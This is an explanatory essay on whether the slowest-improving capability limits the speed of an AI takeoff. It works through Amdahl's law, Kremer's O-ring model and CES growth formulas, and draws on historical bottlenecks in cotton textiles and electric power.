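# Takeoff speed and the weakest-link argument: does the slowest-improving capability set the pace of AI progress?

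## What the weakest-link argument claims about AI takeoff

The weakest-link argument holds that a process that needs many capabilities can advance only as fast as the one that lags furthest behind, which would limit how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) can change research and the economy. For example, a research team might need two weeks to write the code for an experiment that then runs for three weeks. If an AI system writes the code in ten minutes, the team can finish an experiment about every three weeks instead of every five. Even faster coding could then save at most ten more minutes per experiment, because the experiment would still take three weeks to run.

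Economists know a version of this idea as the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the growth economist Charles Jones applies it to AI. He points out that a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The computer inverts matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) asks whether anyone in 1970, told how cheap computing was about to become, would have predicted that the US economy would keep growing at 2 percent a year. The precedent is an imperfect guide to AI, because AI systems might be able to decide which matrix to invert, which those computers could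 not do.

### What takeoff means

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from being roughly as useful as a human to being far more useful. People who argue about takeoff speed often measure different things.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff by capability, as the transition from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can) to superintelligence. According to the research group AI Impacts, he calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. But there is no agreement on where either endpoint lies.

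Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. It asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI spends some months improving its own software, with little visible change in the physical world, and then produces centuries' worth of technology within months or less. On the slow view, the feedback loop needs robots and factories as well as software, so it builds up gradually, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, with AI making research modestly faster or merely keeping it from stagnating. The weakest-link argument can support either the slow view or the sceptical one, depending on how slow the slowest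 part is.

Others measure economic output. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Even a slow takeoff in this sense is fast by ordinary standards. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, while an economy that grows at 2 percent needs 35 years to double. An economist who expects AI to have slow effects and an AI researcher who expects a slow takeoff may therefore expect growth rates that differ by a factor of nearly ten.

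The choice of yardstick also matters because a measure of output has weak links built into it. Suppose AI makes half of what people buy ten times cheaper and leaves the price of the other half unchanged. The same basket of goods now costs 55 percent of what it did. If the first half becomes ten thousand times cheaper, the basket still costs just over 50 percent. A huge difference in what AI can do barely changes the total, so the slowest part could hold back measured output even while the strongest systems improve rapidly.

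Speed is also separate from continuity. A discontinuity is a jump well ahead of the earlier trend, and progress can be very fast without one. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but continuous. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose model the essay discusses, predicted about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of all jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems less than a year later. That path has no jump in it. Progress can also be discontinuous but slow, if a sudden breakthrough in a laboratory is followed by decades in which firms work out how to use it. The older vocabulary made speed and continuity hard to tell apart, since Christiano used "fast takeoff" for a breakthrough within a small group and contrasted it with a continuous acceleration.

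### The argument in three premises

Stated in full, the argument runs:

1. The whole needs every part. More of one part cannot make up for the lack of another.
2. The parts improve at different rates, and the laggard stays slow.
3. Nobody can bypass the laggard by substituting something else for it, by redesigning the process around it, or by redirecting effort towards improving it.

If all three hold, the laggard sets the pace of the whole.

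Premise 1 is the one that economists build into their equations. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat every task in the economy as essential, so total output stays finite even if the output of all tasks but one is infinite. The philosopher David Thorstad applies the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the component processes can become faster and the rest cannot. If the components start out taking equal time, the whole algorithm can speed up at most tenfold, which is still a large gain. Premise 1 on its own only limits the gains, and the limit depends on the share of the work that cannot speed up. The premise also fails for some kinds of work, such as searching for a proof, where one success is enough.

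The argument depends more on the second half of premise 2 than on the first. Uneven progress means only that something always improves slowest, and takeoff will be slow only if that part remains slow. Jones and Tonetti identify human labour as the slow part. By their estimate, the productivity of machines at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of human labour. Thorstad points to hardware, where progress requires mines, factories and power supplies. He grants that engineers may speed up all of these but doubts that they could make every one thousands of times more efficient overnight.

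Most of the disagreement is about premise 3, and part of it concerns substitution between people and AI. *On Jaggedness* (Coey 2026) gives a simple model in which output is the product of performance on each task, so one very poor result makes total output very low. But if it is easy to send each task to whichever does it better, a person or an AI system, only the better performance counts in the product. The tasks that AI does badly no longer matter, because people do them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI must be competent at everything before it is worth much. It is a weaker reply to Jones and Tonetti, because handing a task to a person raises performance on that task only to human level. If the person needs three weeks, the project still takes at least that long.

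Redesigning a process can remove its need for the slowest-improving capability. Chatbots used to make slide presentations by writing code that assembled the slides, and the results were rather dull. One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* describes how Google's NotebookLM dropped the code and drew each slide as a single picture once its image generator was good enough. It may be possible to redesign whole jobs too. Coey argues that existing job descriptions reflect what suited employers before AI, and that employers now have a strong incentive to split jobs into pieces that a machine can take over. Some jobs are too messy to split, though, and the gains stay small if every piece mixes tasks AI does very well with tasks it does badly.

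The remaining issue is redirected effort. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single stock of ideas grows over time and raises productivity on all tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that real firms would aim their research at whichever task was the bottleneck, because that would be most profitable. The objection seems right, but how much it matters is unclear, since Coey admits that extending the model this way is much easier to suggest than to do, and a strong incentive to speed up a clinical trial does not make the patients respond any sooner.

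### The lowest score and the part that limits output

A lagging capability is the one furthest below what a given job requires. It is often not the one with the lowest test score, because AI systems are jagged, meaning that their abilities are uneven across tasks compared with a person's, and many of the gaps are irrelevant to any particular job. A bottleneck, or weak link, is the part of a process whose improvement would most increase the output of the whole.

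One case in The Shape of AI shows that an AI system can score well on tests and still be held back by small gaps in what it can do. Researchers used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to redo a full issue of Cochrane reviews, which are large syntheses of medical studies. The system screened over 146,000 citations, extracted the data and ran the statistics for twelve reviews. In two days it did what the team estimated was about twelve years of work for one person, and it was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or e-mail study authors to ask for unpublished data. These gaps accounted for less than 1 percent of the errors, but the process still needed a human expert because of them.

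The system lacked access to an e-mail account. No test of writing ability would have revealed this, because language models write good e-mails. The same essay lists simple visual puzzles among the things AI does badly, but a literature review contains none. A developer who worked on the lowest-scoring ability would have fixed the puzzles without improving the reviews. Even an e-mail account would not have removed the delay entirely, since the system would still have had to wait for authors to reply.

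The bottleneck can also lie outside AI. One Useful Thing gives the example of drug development, where AI can now identify promising candidates far faster than older methods. Researchers still have to recruit, dose and monitor patients in clinical trials, and the US Food and Drug Administration still has to review the results. If the supply of good drug ideas rises tenfold, the rate of approval becomes the limit, and better AI scores on chemistry tests would not raise it.

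Economists sometimes use the word "bottleneck" more strictly. Under a definition by the economist Pascual Restrepo, which *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) restates, a task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when either the amount of that task or the value of doing a little more of it also grows without limit. This definition concerns the very long run, so a task that holds up a laboratory this year could fall outside it if output can eventually keep growing without more of that task.

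### Which tasks are likely to lag

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, are often easy to automate, while tasks they do without thinking, such as recognising and picking up a cup, are often very hard. It implies that perception and physical skill will lag well behind abstract reasoning.

The prediction matters because premise 2 needs a reason for the slowest-improving capability to stay slow. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* gives physical tasks that role, but it assumes rather than shows that some physical tasks are essential. With finite computing power, human work can survive because automating it costs too much. With unlimited computing power, the result requires at least one essential physical task to have an infinite automation cost, which is a strong assumption. Jones and Tonetti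 (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, the slides for a talk on their project, make a weaker assumption based on the paradox: automation, on average, first reaches the tasks at which human labour is least productive, leaving people with the tasks they are good at.

Coey doubts that the paradox is much of a guide to mental work. Evolution rewarded people for recognising faces, using language and guessing what others think, so the paradox implies that machines should be poor at all three. But AI has progressed steadily towards or past human level in these skills. It might make similar progress in scientific judgement, and Coey can imagine a system that reproduces Einstein's 1905 discoveries from what physicists knew in 1904 but sells business software less well than the best salesperson.

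### Who uses the argument, and for what

Growth economists use the weakest-link argument to explain why a very capable technology might change the economy slowly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones suggested that growth may depend more on "what is essential and yet hard to improve" than on what people already do well. Jones and Tonetti used this idea to make forecasts. But the literature survey in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) includes a model in which growth can explode despite the bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

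Critics of rapid automation of AI research also use the weakest-link argument. Thorstad argues against the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems at an accelerating rate. He thinks one component that is slow to improve could delay the whole loop. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) places the limit at the end of the process, where human verification is scarce because AI can produce work cheaply but people still have to check it. These arguments share a form but differ on which part is slow, so evidence against one may not refute the others.

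The same premises can also imply a jump in capability. If a system needs every part, it may be nearly useless without one, and adding the missing part may let the others do everything they were already capable of. One Useful Thing predicts that AI will lurch forward each time a lab removes a bottleneck, and in Jones and Tonetti's simulations growth explodes only once the last weak links are gone. Christiano is not persuaded that AGI will arrive this way. He argues that someone will build a slightly worse version first, and that it will already have transformed the world. His reply assumes that a system missing one part is only slightly worse, which premise 1 denies for systems that need every part.

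## How one slow part limits a whole: the mathematics

How much a system loses when one part is slow or missing depends on how its parts combine. Economists and computer scientists use four main formulas for this. Only one of them makes the worst part the sole limit on the whole. In the other three, improving the better parts still helps, and how much it helps determines whether a lagging capability would slow an AI takeoff a great deal or hardly at all.

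### The strict minimum

The harshest formula sets output equal to the worst part:

$$Y = \min(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n)$$

Here Y is the output of the whole, and each x is the output that one part can support. Suppose a drug laboratory can design 1,000 compounds a month, synthesise 200 and test 50. It finishes 50 a month. Software that designs a million compounds a month would not increase that output, but a second testing team would double it. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Stojkoski, 2025) traces weak-link models back to the economist Wassily Leontief, who in 1936 studied how industries depend on one another's products.

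If testing capacity grows 2 percent a year, so does the laboratory's output, however much design improves. This holds only while testing has the lowest capacity. Once testing capacity has quadrupled to 200, synthesis limits output just as much, and adding testing teams no longer increases it.

A part can be slow because its capacity is low or because it improves slowly, and one can be true without the other. Suppose one part improves 2 percent a year but starts with 100 times the capacity of another that improves 50 percent a year. The whole grows 50 percent a year for almost twelve years, until the faster-improving part catches up, and 2 percent a year after that. So a capability that barely improves can go a long time without limiting the whole if it starts far enough ahead.

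The strict minimum also holds only if resources can't move between parts. If the laboratory retrains its idle designers to run tests, output rises even without a better way to test.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law covers a process whose stages happen one after another, so that their times add up. Let p be the share of the original time that goes to the stages someone speeds up, and let s be the factor by which those stages get faster. The whole process speeds up by

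$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If 90 percent of the work becomes ten times faster, the process takes 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19 of its original time, a speed-up of 5.3. Making the same stages a hundred times faster gives a speed-up of 9.2. However much those stages improve, the speed-up cannot exceed 10, because the other tenth of the work still takes as long as before. UMSL's *Moore's Law*, a page of course notes, gives the general ceiling as 1/(1−p), where p is the share of the original time spent on the stages that improve. In the earlier example, with two weeks of coding and three weeks of running the experiment, p is 0.4 if only the coding gets faster, so the ceiling is about 1.7.

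Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the argument without equations while defending the single fast processor against proposals to link many processors together. Amdahl (1967) reported that data-management housekeeping had accounted for about 40 percent of the instructions computers executed, and that this share had barely changed in ten years. Housekeeping seemed to be sequential, so extra processors could not share it. He thought a specialised machine might halve it but would very probably not cut it to a third, and concluded that housekeeping alone limited the speedup to between five and seven times. The modern formula gives similar limits. Halving the housekeeping leaves 20 percent of the original work and a maximum speedup of 5, and cutting it to a third leaves 13 percent and a maximum of 7.5. Amdahl argued that effort spent on parallel processing would be wasted unless sequential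 processing improved by nearly as much.

The slow stage does not hold the process back much at first. If it takes 10 percent of the time and engineers can improve the other stages, doubling the speed of those other stages makes the whole process 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the speed of the slow stage makes it only 1.05 times as fast. After a tenfold improvement in the other stages, the slow stage takes up 53 percent of the remaining time. Doubling its speed would then make the process 36 percent faster, compared with 31 percent for doubling the speed of the others again. If a bottleneck is the part whose improvement would help most, the slow stage becomes the bottleneck only once everything else is about nine times as fast, so someone who looked for bottlenecks before the improvement began would have picked the wrong part.

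The law also assumes that the size of the job is fixed. Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out, in a note printed with a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, that larger problems can shrink the sequential share until it hardly matters. Take a job with one hour of sequential work and nine hours of work that processors can share. Ten processors finish it in 1.9 hours. If the job has ten times as much shareable work, ten processors finish it in ten hours, whereas one processor would need 91, so the speed-up is 9.1. Similarly, if coding took very little effort, researchers might run more elaborate experiments rather than finish the old ones slightly sooner. This helps only if the sequential part stays the same size and the bigger experiment is worth running.

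Amdahl thought the sequential part would eventually get faster. He wrote that engineers had overcome each earlier obstacle, but that it is hard to foresee how they will overcome a given bottleneck, because an easy one would already be gone. Both observations apply to AI. The capabilities that still lag are probably the harder ones, so past progress on easier capabilities may be a poor guide to how fast they will improve. But Amdahl's formula takes the slow share as given, so it cannot be used to predict how long that share will last.

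### The O-ring model

Some processes depend on every step going right. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, gave expected output as

$$E(y) = k^{\alpha}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right) nB$$

The important part of the formula is the middle, which multiplies together the values of q for all n tasks. Each q is the share of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, after a worker has done that task. A q of 0.95 can mean a 95 percent chance of perfect work and a 5 percent chance of ruining the product, or work that always reduces its value by 5 percent. Capital is k, the exponent α sets how much capital matters, and B is the output per worker with one unit of capital when nobody makes a mistake. Kremer assumes that workers' mistakes are independent.

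If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, a ten-step process succeeds 90 percent of the time and a hundred-step process 37 percent. Raising each step to 99.9 percent brings the hundred-step process to 90 percent, so a small improvement in reliability can make a long process usable. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that better AI brings non-linear productivity gains when firms let it run several steps in a row.

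Now suppose that nine of the ten steps each succeed 99 percent of the time and the other succeeds half the time. The whole process then succeeds 46 percent of the time. If any one step's success rate rises by 1 percent of its current value, for example from 50 to 50.5 percent, the success rate of the whole also rises by 1 percent. The worst step differs only in having the most room to improve. Perfecting it would double the success rate of the whole to 91 percent, while perfecting all nine of the others would raise it only to 50 percent.

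A product can grow quickly even if one of its factors stagnates. If one factor grows 50 percent a year and another grows 2 percent, their product grows 53 percent. Progress slows in Kremer's O-ring model because a success rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so once the good steps are nearly perfect, any further gain has to come from the bad ones. The weakest-link argument is often called the O-ring argument, but the O-ring model supports a milder conclusion than a model in which the weakest part alone sets the output.

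It is also unclear what counts as one step. Kremer points out that waiting on a table can count as one task, with a q of 0.97, or as three (order, food and bill), each with a q of about 0.99. The product is 0.97 either way. A strict minimum of the success rates would be 0.97 for the single task and 0.99 for the three, so it depends on how the work is divided into tasks.

Two of the model's assumptions are doubtful for AI. Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, since two mediocre chefs do not make one good one. But an AI system can often attempt a step again. If somebody can reliably recognise a success, only the best attempt matters, so four independent attempts at a step that works half the time will succeed 94 percent of the time. The model also treats every step as fully necessary. Hidalgo and Stojkoski relax this in their study of which industries grow in which countries.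 In the simplest version of their model, each capability contributes a factor of 1 − d(1 − r), where d is the probability that an activity needs the capability and r is the probability that the economy has it. If an activity needs a capability one time in ten and the economy lacks it entirely, output falls by only 10 percent. In another version, output falls to zero when any required capability is missing.

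Because the success rates of the steps multiply, improving the other steps makes it more profitable to fix the weakest one. With nine steps at 90 percent, each percentage point added to the tenth raises the success rate of the whole by 0.39 points. With nine steps at 99 percent, it adds 0.91 points. Kremer gives the example of McDonald's in Russia, which could not buy good enough beef locally and was not allowed to import it, so it arranged its own beef production. But he doubts that markets will remove bottlenecks in public goods such as electricity or policing. A bottleneck can also discourage investment in everything else. If every worker in the economy became half as good at two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, output would fall by 75 percent, and so would the return to improving any other skill.

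### The CES function

Economists usually combine tasks with a formula in which a single number sets how severe the weak links are. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function is

$$Y = \left(\sum_i \alpha_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Each subscripted Y is the output of one task, and each α is that task's weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. As σ approaches 0, the formula becomes a strict minimum. As σ approaches 1, it becomes a product, with the weights as exponents. When σ is very large, it is close to a weighted sum, and any task can stand in for any other.

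When σ is below 1, the exponent inside the bracket is negative, which makes every task essential. The case σ = 0.5 is the easiest to follow, because the exponent is then −1 and each task enters as a reciprocal. For two tasks of equal weight,

$$Y = \frac{2}{1/Y_1 + 1/Y_2}$$

One task can reduce total output to zero but can raise it only to a finite level. If the first task's output falls to zero, its reciprocal becomes infinite and total output is zero. If the first task's output becomes infinite, its reciprocal vanishes and total output is twice that of the second task. With one task at 1 and the other at 100, total output is 1.98, compared with 10 when σ is 1 and about 30 when σ is 2.

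At σ = 1, a missing task still reduces output to zero, but a task done only in small amounts no longer caps total output. A task does both only when σ is below 1. Under Restrepo's definition in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, a task is a bottleneck if the value of doing a little more of it grows without limit whenever total output does. In a CES function, that value is α times the ratio of total output to the task's output, raised to the power 1/σ, so it grows without limit at any finite σ. A task can therefore be a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense without capping total output.

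### What infinite productivity in some tasks would add

Suppose AI makes one group of tasks infinitely productive and changes nothing else. Jones and Tonetti derive the gain in a few steps. Call the improved group F and the rest R, and write ρ for (σ − 1)/σ, which is negative when σ is below 1. Before the change,

$$Y^{\rho} = \alpha_F Y_F^{\rho} + \alpha_R Y_R^{\rho}$$

In a competitive market, each term on the right divided by the left-hand side is that group's share of total costs. Let s be the cost share of group F, so that R has a share of 1 − s. When the output of F becomes infinite, its term vanishes because ρ is negative, and only the term for R remains. Dividing that term by the old left-hand side gives

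$$\left(\frac{Y_{new}}{Y}\right)^{\rho} = 1 - s$$

and therefore

$$\frac{Y_{new}}{Y} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the formula gives Amdahl's ceiling with shares of cost in place of shares of time. The table applies the formula to three cases. The first is software, which is about 2 percent of US output. The second is half of all paid labour, which Jones and Tonetti use as a rough stand-in for cognitive work and which is about a third of output. The third is a hypothetical 90 percent of costs.

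| Share of costs made infinitely productive | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.007 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third | 1.14 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% | 2.2 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

For software, the gain is small at all three values of σ, although it would grow without limit as σ approached 1. For larger shares, σ makes a large difference even within the range of the table. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in slides from January 2026 and found that infinitely productive cognitive work would raise output by 50 percent. In their March 2026 paper they used 0.3, and the gain fell to less than 20 percent. Researchers do not know σ precisely enough to choose between these results. For AI research, the estimates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) range from 2.58 to about zero, depending on how the model specifies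 the inputs.

The formula also assumes that people whose work is automated stay idle. Suppose instead that every task uses the same kind of labour and that people can move freely to the remaining tasks. Those tasks then get 1/(1 − s) times as much labour, which changes the exponent from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ). With a third of costs automated and σ at 0.3, the gain rises from 19 percent to 78 percent. The truth probably lies somewhere in between, because not all workers can switch so easily. A programmer who loses their job, for example, can't immediately work as an electrician. But 19 percent is not a general upper limit on what automating a third of the economy could add.

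People can redirect capital too. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that get better at tasks as they accumulate data. In this model, investment leans towards the tasks with little data when σ is at most 1. When tasks replace one another easily enough, investment can instead flow to the tasks that are already ahead, which widens the gap. So weak links create an incentive to strengthen them, though doing so may not be possible.

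### A limit on the level and a limit on the growth rate

The infinite-productivity formula puts a ceiling on output but doesn't limit how fast output can reach it. Jones and Tonetti call the 50 percent gain a one-time effect on the level of output. If it arrived over a decade, it would add roughly 4 to 5 percentage points to annual growth during that decade and nothing afterward. A process with a tenfold ceiling could reach it in three years by more than doubling every year. So someone can accept that weak links cap the gains from AI at some large multiple and still expect a fast takeoff up to that cap.

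A limit on long-run growth also requires that the lagging tasks keep improving slowly and never stop mattering. Suppose a whole has two parts that both start at 1 with equal weights, and σ is 0.5. The leader improves 50 percent a year and the laggard 2 percent. The whole grows about 21 percent in year one, 8 percent in year five and 3 percent in year ten. By then the leader has improved 58-fold and the laggard by 22 percent, while the whole is 2.4 times its original size. The whole ends up growing almost as slowly as the laggard, but only after the leader has pulled far ahead, and its average growth over the decade is about 9 percent a year.

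The same two parts behave very differently at other values of σ.

| σ | Growth in year 1 | Growth in year 5 | Growth in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict minimum) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 3% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 8% | 3% |
| 1 | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 25% | 34% | 42% |

Growth in year one is similar throughout the table, except in the strict-minimum case, because the growth of the whole is roughly an average of the growth of its parts, weighted by their shares of cost, and both parts start with half the cost. The value of σ determines how those shares then change. If σ is below 1, the leader's share shrinks as its work becomes cheaper, and if σ is above 1, its share grows as people use more of its work in place of the laggard's. Early evidence about takeoff is therefore hard to interpret, because a burst of growth in the first year or two is consistent both with a weak link that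 will soon end it and with no weak link at all.

The slowdown comes sooner when the leader improves faster. If the leader improves fourfold every year and σ is again 0.5, the whole grows 63 percent in year one but only about 3 percent in year four, when it is already close to the ceiling of twice the laggard's output. The leading part has improved 256-fold by then, but an observer might conclude from the slowdown that the technology had disappointed.

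### When the worst part sets the pace

The slowest-improving part sets the exact pace of the whole if the whole is a strict minimum of its parts, that part already has the least capacity relative to need, and nobody can move resources to it. When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is between 0 and 1, the whole's growth rate only approaches that of the slowest part.

The claim that the slowest part sets the pace is roughly true when σ is well below 1, the fast part is far ahead and the set of lagging tasks stays the same. The whole then grows at the slow part's rate plus the fast part's cost share times the gap between their growth rates, so the claim holds approximately once that share is small. Jones and Tonetti use a version of this sum for the US private business sector since 1950. Machines accounted for about 35 percent of costs, and their productivity at individual tasks grew about 3.6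 percentage points a year faster than people's. People's own improvement, together with all other sources, contributed about −0.1 points. In total, total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that go into it, grew about 1.2 percent a year. Even in this model, which is built around weak links, the slow part did not set the pace in that period, because machines' share of costs was far too large for the approximation to hold.

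The claim is false when σ is 1 or more. At exactly 1, a laggard reduces growth by a constant amount. Above 1, the whole eventually grows at the leader's rate. Within the same economy, σ can be below 1 for some combinations and above 1 for others. In *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, an earlier paper by Jones, the inputs to production are complements, so one bad input can greatly reduce output, but consumers substitute easily between finished goods, so total output depends disproportionately on the most productive industries. Jones and Tonetti likewise assume a σ of 0.3 between tasks but perfect substitution between people and machines within each task. The value of σ for AI therefore depends on which parts are being combined.

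The claim also fails when tasks keep leaving the lagging set. In the Jones and Tonetti model, automation moves tasks from slowly improving people to fast-improving machines, and the same number of workers then concentrate on fewer tasks. If people are equally good at all the tasks they still do, the effective productivity of labour grows at people's own rate of improvement plus

$$\frac{x}{1-\sigma}$$

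where x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. For US private business they estimate x at 1.7 percent, which with σ at 0.3 adds about 2.4 percentage points a year. That accounts for all of the measured growth in labour's effective productivity, leaving nothing for people getting better at the tasks themselves. The estimate is shaky, because the authors took x from ChatGPT's judgements about which tasks firms had automated and when. If the true figure were half as large, improvement by people and other sources would account for up to 1.1 points a year. The mechanism does not depend on the exact figure, though. If AI raised x to 10 percent a year, it would add about 14 points to the growth of labour's effective productivity, and output per person would grow about as fast as long as labour's share of income held steady. People would still be improving at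 their old slow rate.

How long this can continue depends on which tasks are left. If 5 percent of tasks never leave the lagging set, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, although output would by then be much higher. If firms automate every task, people's slow improvement no longer limits growth, and in the Jones and Tonetti model growth explodes. If the share of human tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, growth can either explode or stay finite, and Jones and Tonetti have constructed examples of both.

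## What past technologies show about lagging components

Predicting a slow takeoff from these formulas requires assuming that the slowest component stays slow and that nobody can work around it. We can test both assumptions against the history of technology, because engineers have dealt with lagging components for centuries. They solved some of these problems within a few years, while others took decades.

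### Weaving and spinning

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg thought that lagging components attract the work that lets them catch up. In *The Direction of Technological Change* (1969), he argued that the parts of a complex technology are rarely well matched. When one part improves, the parts around it limit how much the improvement helps, and the people who run the process can see which part to work on next. The British cotton industry was one of his examples.

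In 1733 John Kay patented the flying shuttle, which let a weaver send the thread across the loom by pulling a cord. It roughly doubled how much cloth one weaver could make. It already took several hand spinners to supply one weaver, so as the shuttle spread through the cotton trade in the 1750s and 1760s, weavers ran short of yarn. James Hargreaves built the spinning jenny in about 1764, Richard Arkwright patented the water frame in 1769, and Samuel Crompton finished the spinning mule in 1779. According to Stanley Chapman's *The Cotton Industry in the Industrial Revolution* (1972), spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour by hand in eighteenth-century India, about 2,000 on Crompton's mule in 1780, and about 300 on power-assisted mules in 1795.

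Weaving then became the limit. The clergyman Edmund Cartwright recalled some Manchester men predicting in 1784 that, once Arkwright's patent expired, mills would spin more cotton than there were hands to weave. Cartwright patented a power loom the next year, but it worked badly, and so did many of its successors. According to Edward Baines's *History of the Cotton Manufacture in Great Britain* (1835), Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and about 100,000 in 1833.

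Rosenberg was right that inventors could see from the imbalance which problem to work on. But the imbalance didn't make that problem any easier, and more than 30 years passed between Cartwright's patent and the widespread use of power looms.

The cotton industry grew quickly in the meantime. Baines put Britain's imports of raw cotton at about 18 million pounds in 1785 and 56 million in 1800, when there were hardly any power looms. Employers hired more people to weave by hand, perhaps 240,000 of them by 1820, and merchants sold some of the extra yarn abroad. So although weaving was the weak link for decades, the industry grew faster than looms improved. Hiring worked because more people could learn to weave, whereas extra workers would not shorten a clinical trial in the same way.

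Easing one limit can also force changes in parts that had worked well. Rosenberg's example was high-speed steel, which from about 1900 let machine tools cut metal several times faster. The existing machines could not withstand the greater forces, so their makers had to redesign the frames, gears and drives.

### The reverse salient in electric power

The historian Thomas Hughes described a similar pattern in electric power in *Networks of Power* (1983). He called a component that holds back a growing technical system a "reverse salient", a military term for a section of an advancing front that has fallen behind the rest. He thought that inventors and engineers concentrate on such components.

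Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882. It supplied direct current at about 110 volts. A station of this kind could serve customers only within about a mile, and a better generator would not have extended that range, because the limit came from power lost in the wires. A wire that carries a current I at a voltage V delivers power VI, but it loses I²R as heat, where R is the wire's resistance. At ten times the voltage, the same power needs a tenth of the current, so the same wire loses a hundredth as much. But customers' lamps could not run on high voltage, and engineers had no practical way to lower the voltage of direct current when it arrived.

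Edison rearranged the wiring so that it needed less than half as much copper, which made the network cheaper but left it local. Other engineers switched to alternating current, because a transformer can raise its voltage for transmission and lower it at the other end. William Stanley lit Great Barrington, Massachusetts, this way in 1886. Alternating current had its own weak point, the lack of a good motor, and Nikola Tesla patented one in 1888. By 1896 power from Niagara Falls was reaching Buffalo, more than 20 miles away.

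In this case, the limit lasted about 14 years, and nobody found a way to send low-voltage direct current much further. Hughes concluded that when engineers cannot correct a reverse salient within the existing system, they may solve the problem by building a competing system. This is a clear exception to premise 3, which says that nobody can redesign the process around the lagging component.

Histories of invention probably make such exceptions look more common than they are, because historians tend to write about problems that somebody solved. Edison spent most of the first decade of the 1900s developing a battery for electric cars, and by the time he had a reliable one, petrol cars were taking over the market. Batteries still lagged long after that. *Bottlenecks* (2024), which looks at why US productivity has grown slowly despite rapid progress in some inputs, uses slow progress in batteries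 as an example of a bottleneck.

### Why some components are hard to improve

Rosenberg and Hughes explain why people work on lagging components, but not why some take so much longer to fix than others. One possible reason is that some components are hard to change without disturbing the rest of the design. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues modeled this mathematically in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009).

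The simplest version has a single component whose cost lies between 0 and 1. Engineers keep trying new designs, each with a random cost in that range, and adopt one only if it is cheaper than the current design. If the current cost is c, an attempt succeeds with probability c. A success halves the cost on average, which makes the next success about half as likely. After t attempts the expected cost is 1/(1 + t), so each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many attempts as the one before.

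Now suppose that changing one component also changes the costs of others, so that each attempt affects d components in total. Engineers keep the change only if the combined cost of all d components falls. This is less likely when d is large, because an improvement in one component often makes another one worse. After many attempts, the total cost follows

$$c \propto t^{-1/(\gamma d)}$$

where γ measures how hard it is to improve components in general. If γ is 1, cutting the cost tenfold takes ten times as many attempts when d is 1 and a thousand times as many when d is 3. The number of components in the whole technology does not affect this long-run rate.

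In most real designs, some components affect many others and some affect few. Engineers can make a component cheaper by redesigning it or by redesigning another component that affects it. Its long-run rate of improvement depends on whichever of these changes affects the fewest components. McNerney and colleagues find that number for every component and call the largest one d\*, which replaces d in the formula. The hardest component to improve sets the long-run pace of the whole technology because costs add up, like the times in Amdahl's law, and the components that improve faster eventually make up almost none of the total.

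In one simulated design with seven components, the slowest had a value of 4 and the next slowest a value of 2. The total cost barely moved for long periods, then dropped sharply when an attempt to improve the slowest component succeeded. After each drop, the next-slowest component influenced the pace for a while. In another simulated design, four components tied for slowest, and the cost fell much more steadily. So a technology with a single severe bottleneck may improve in jumps, even though its long-run rate of improvement is low.

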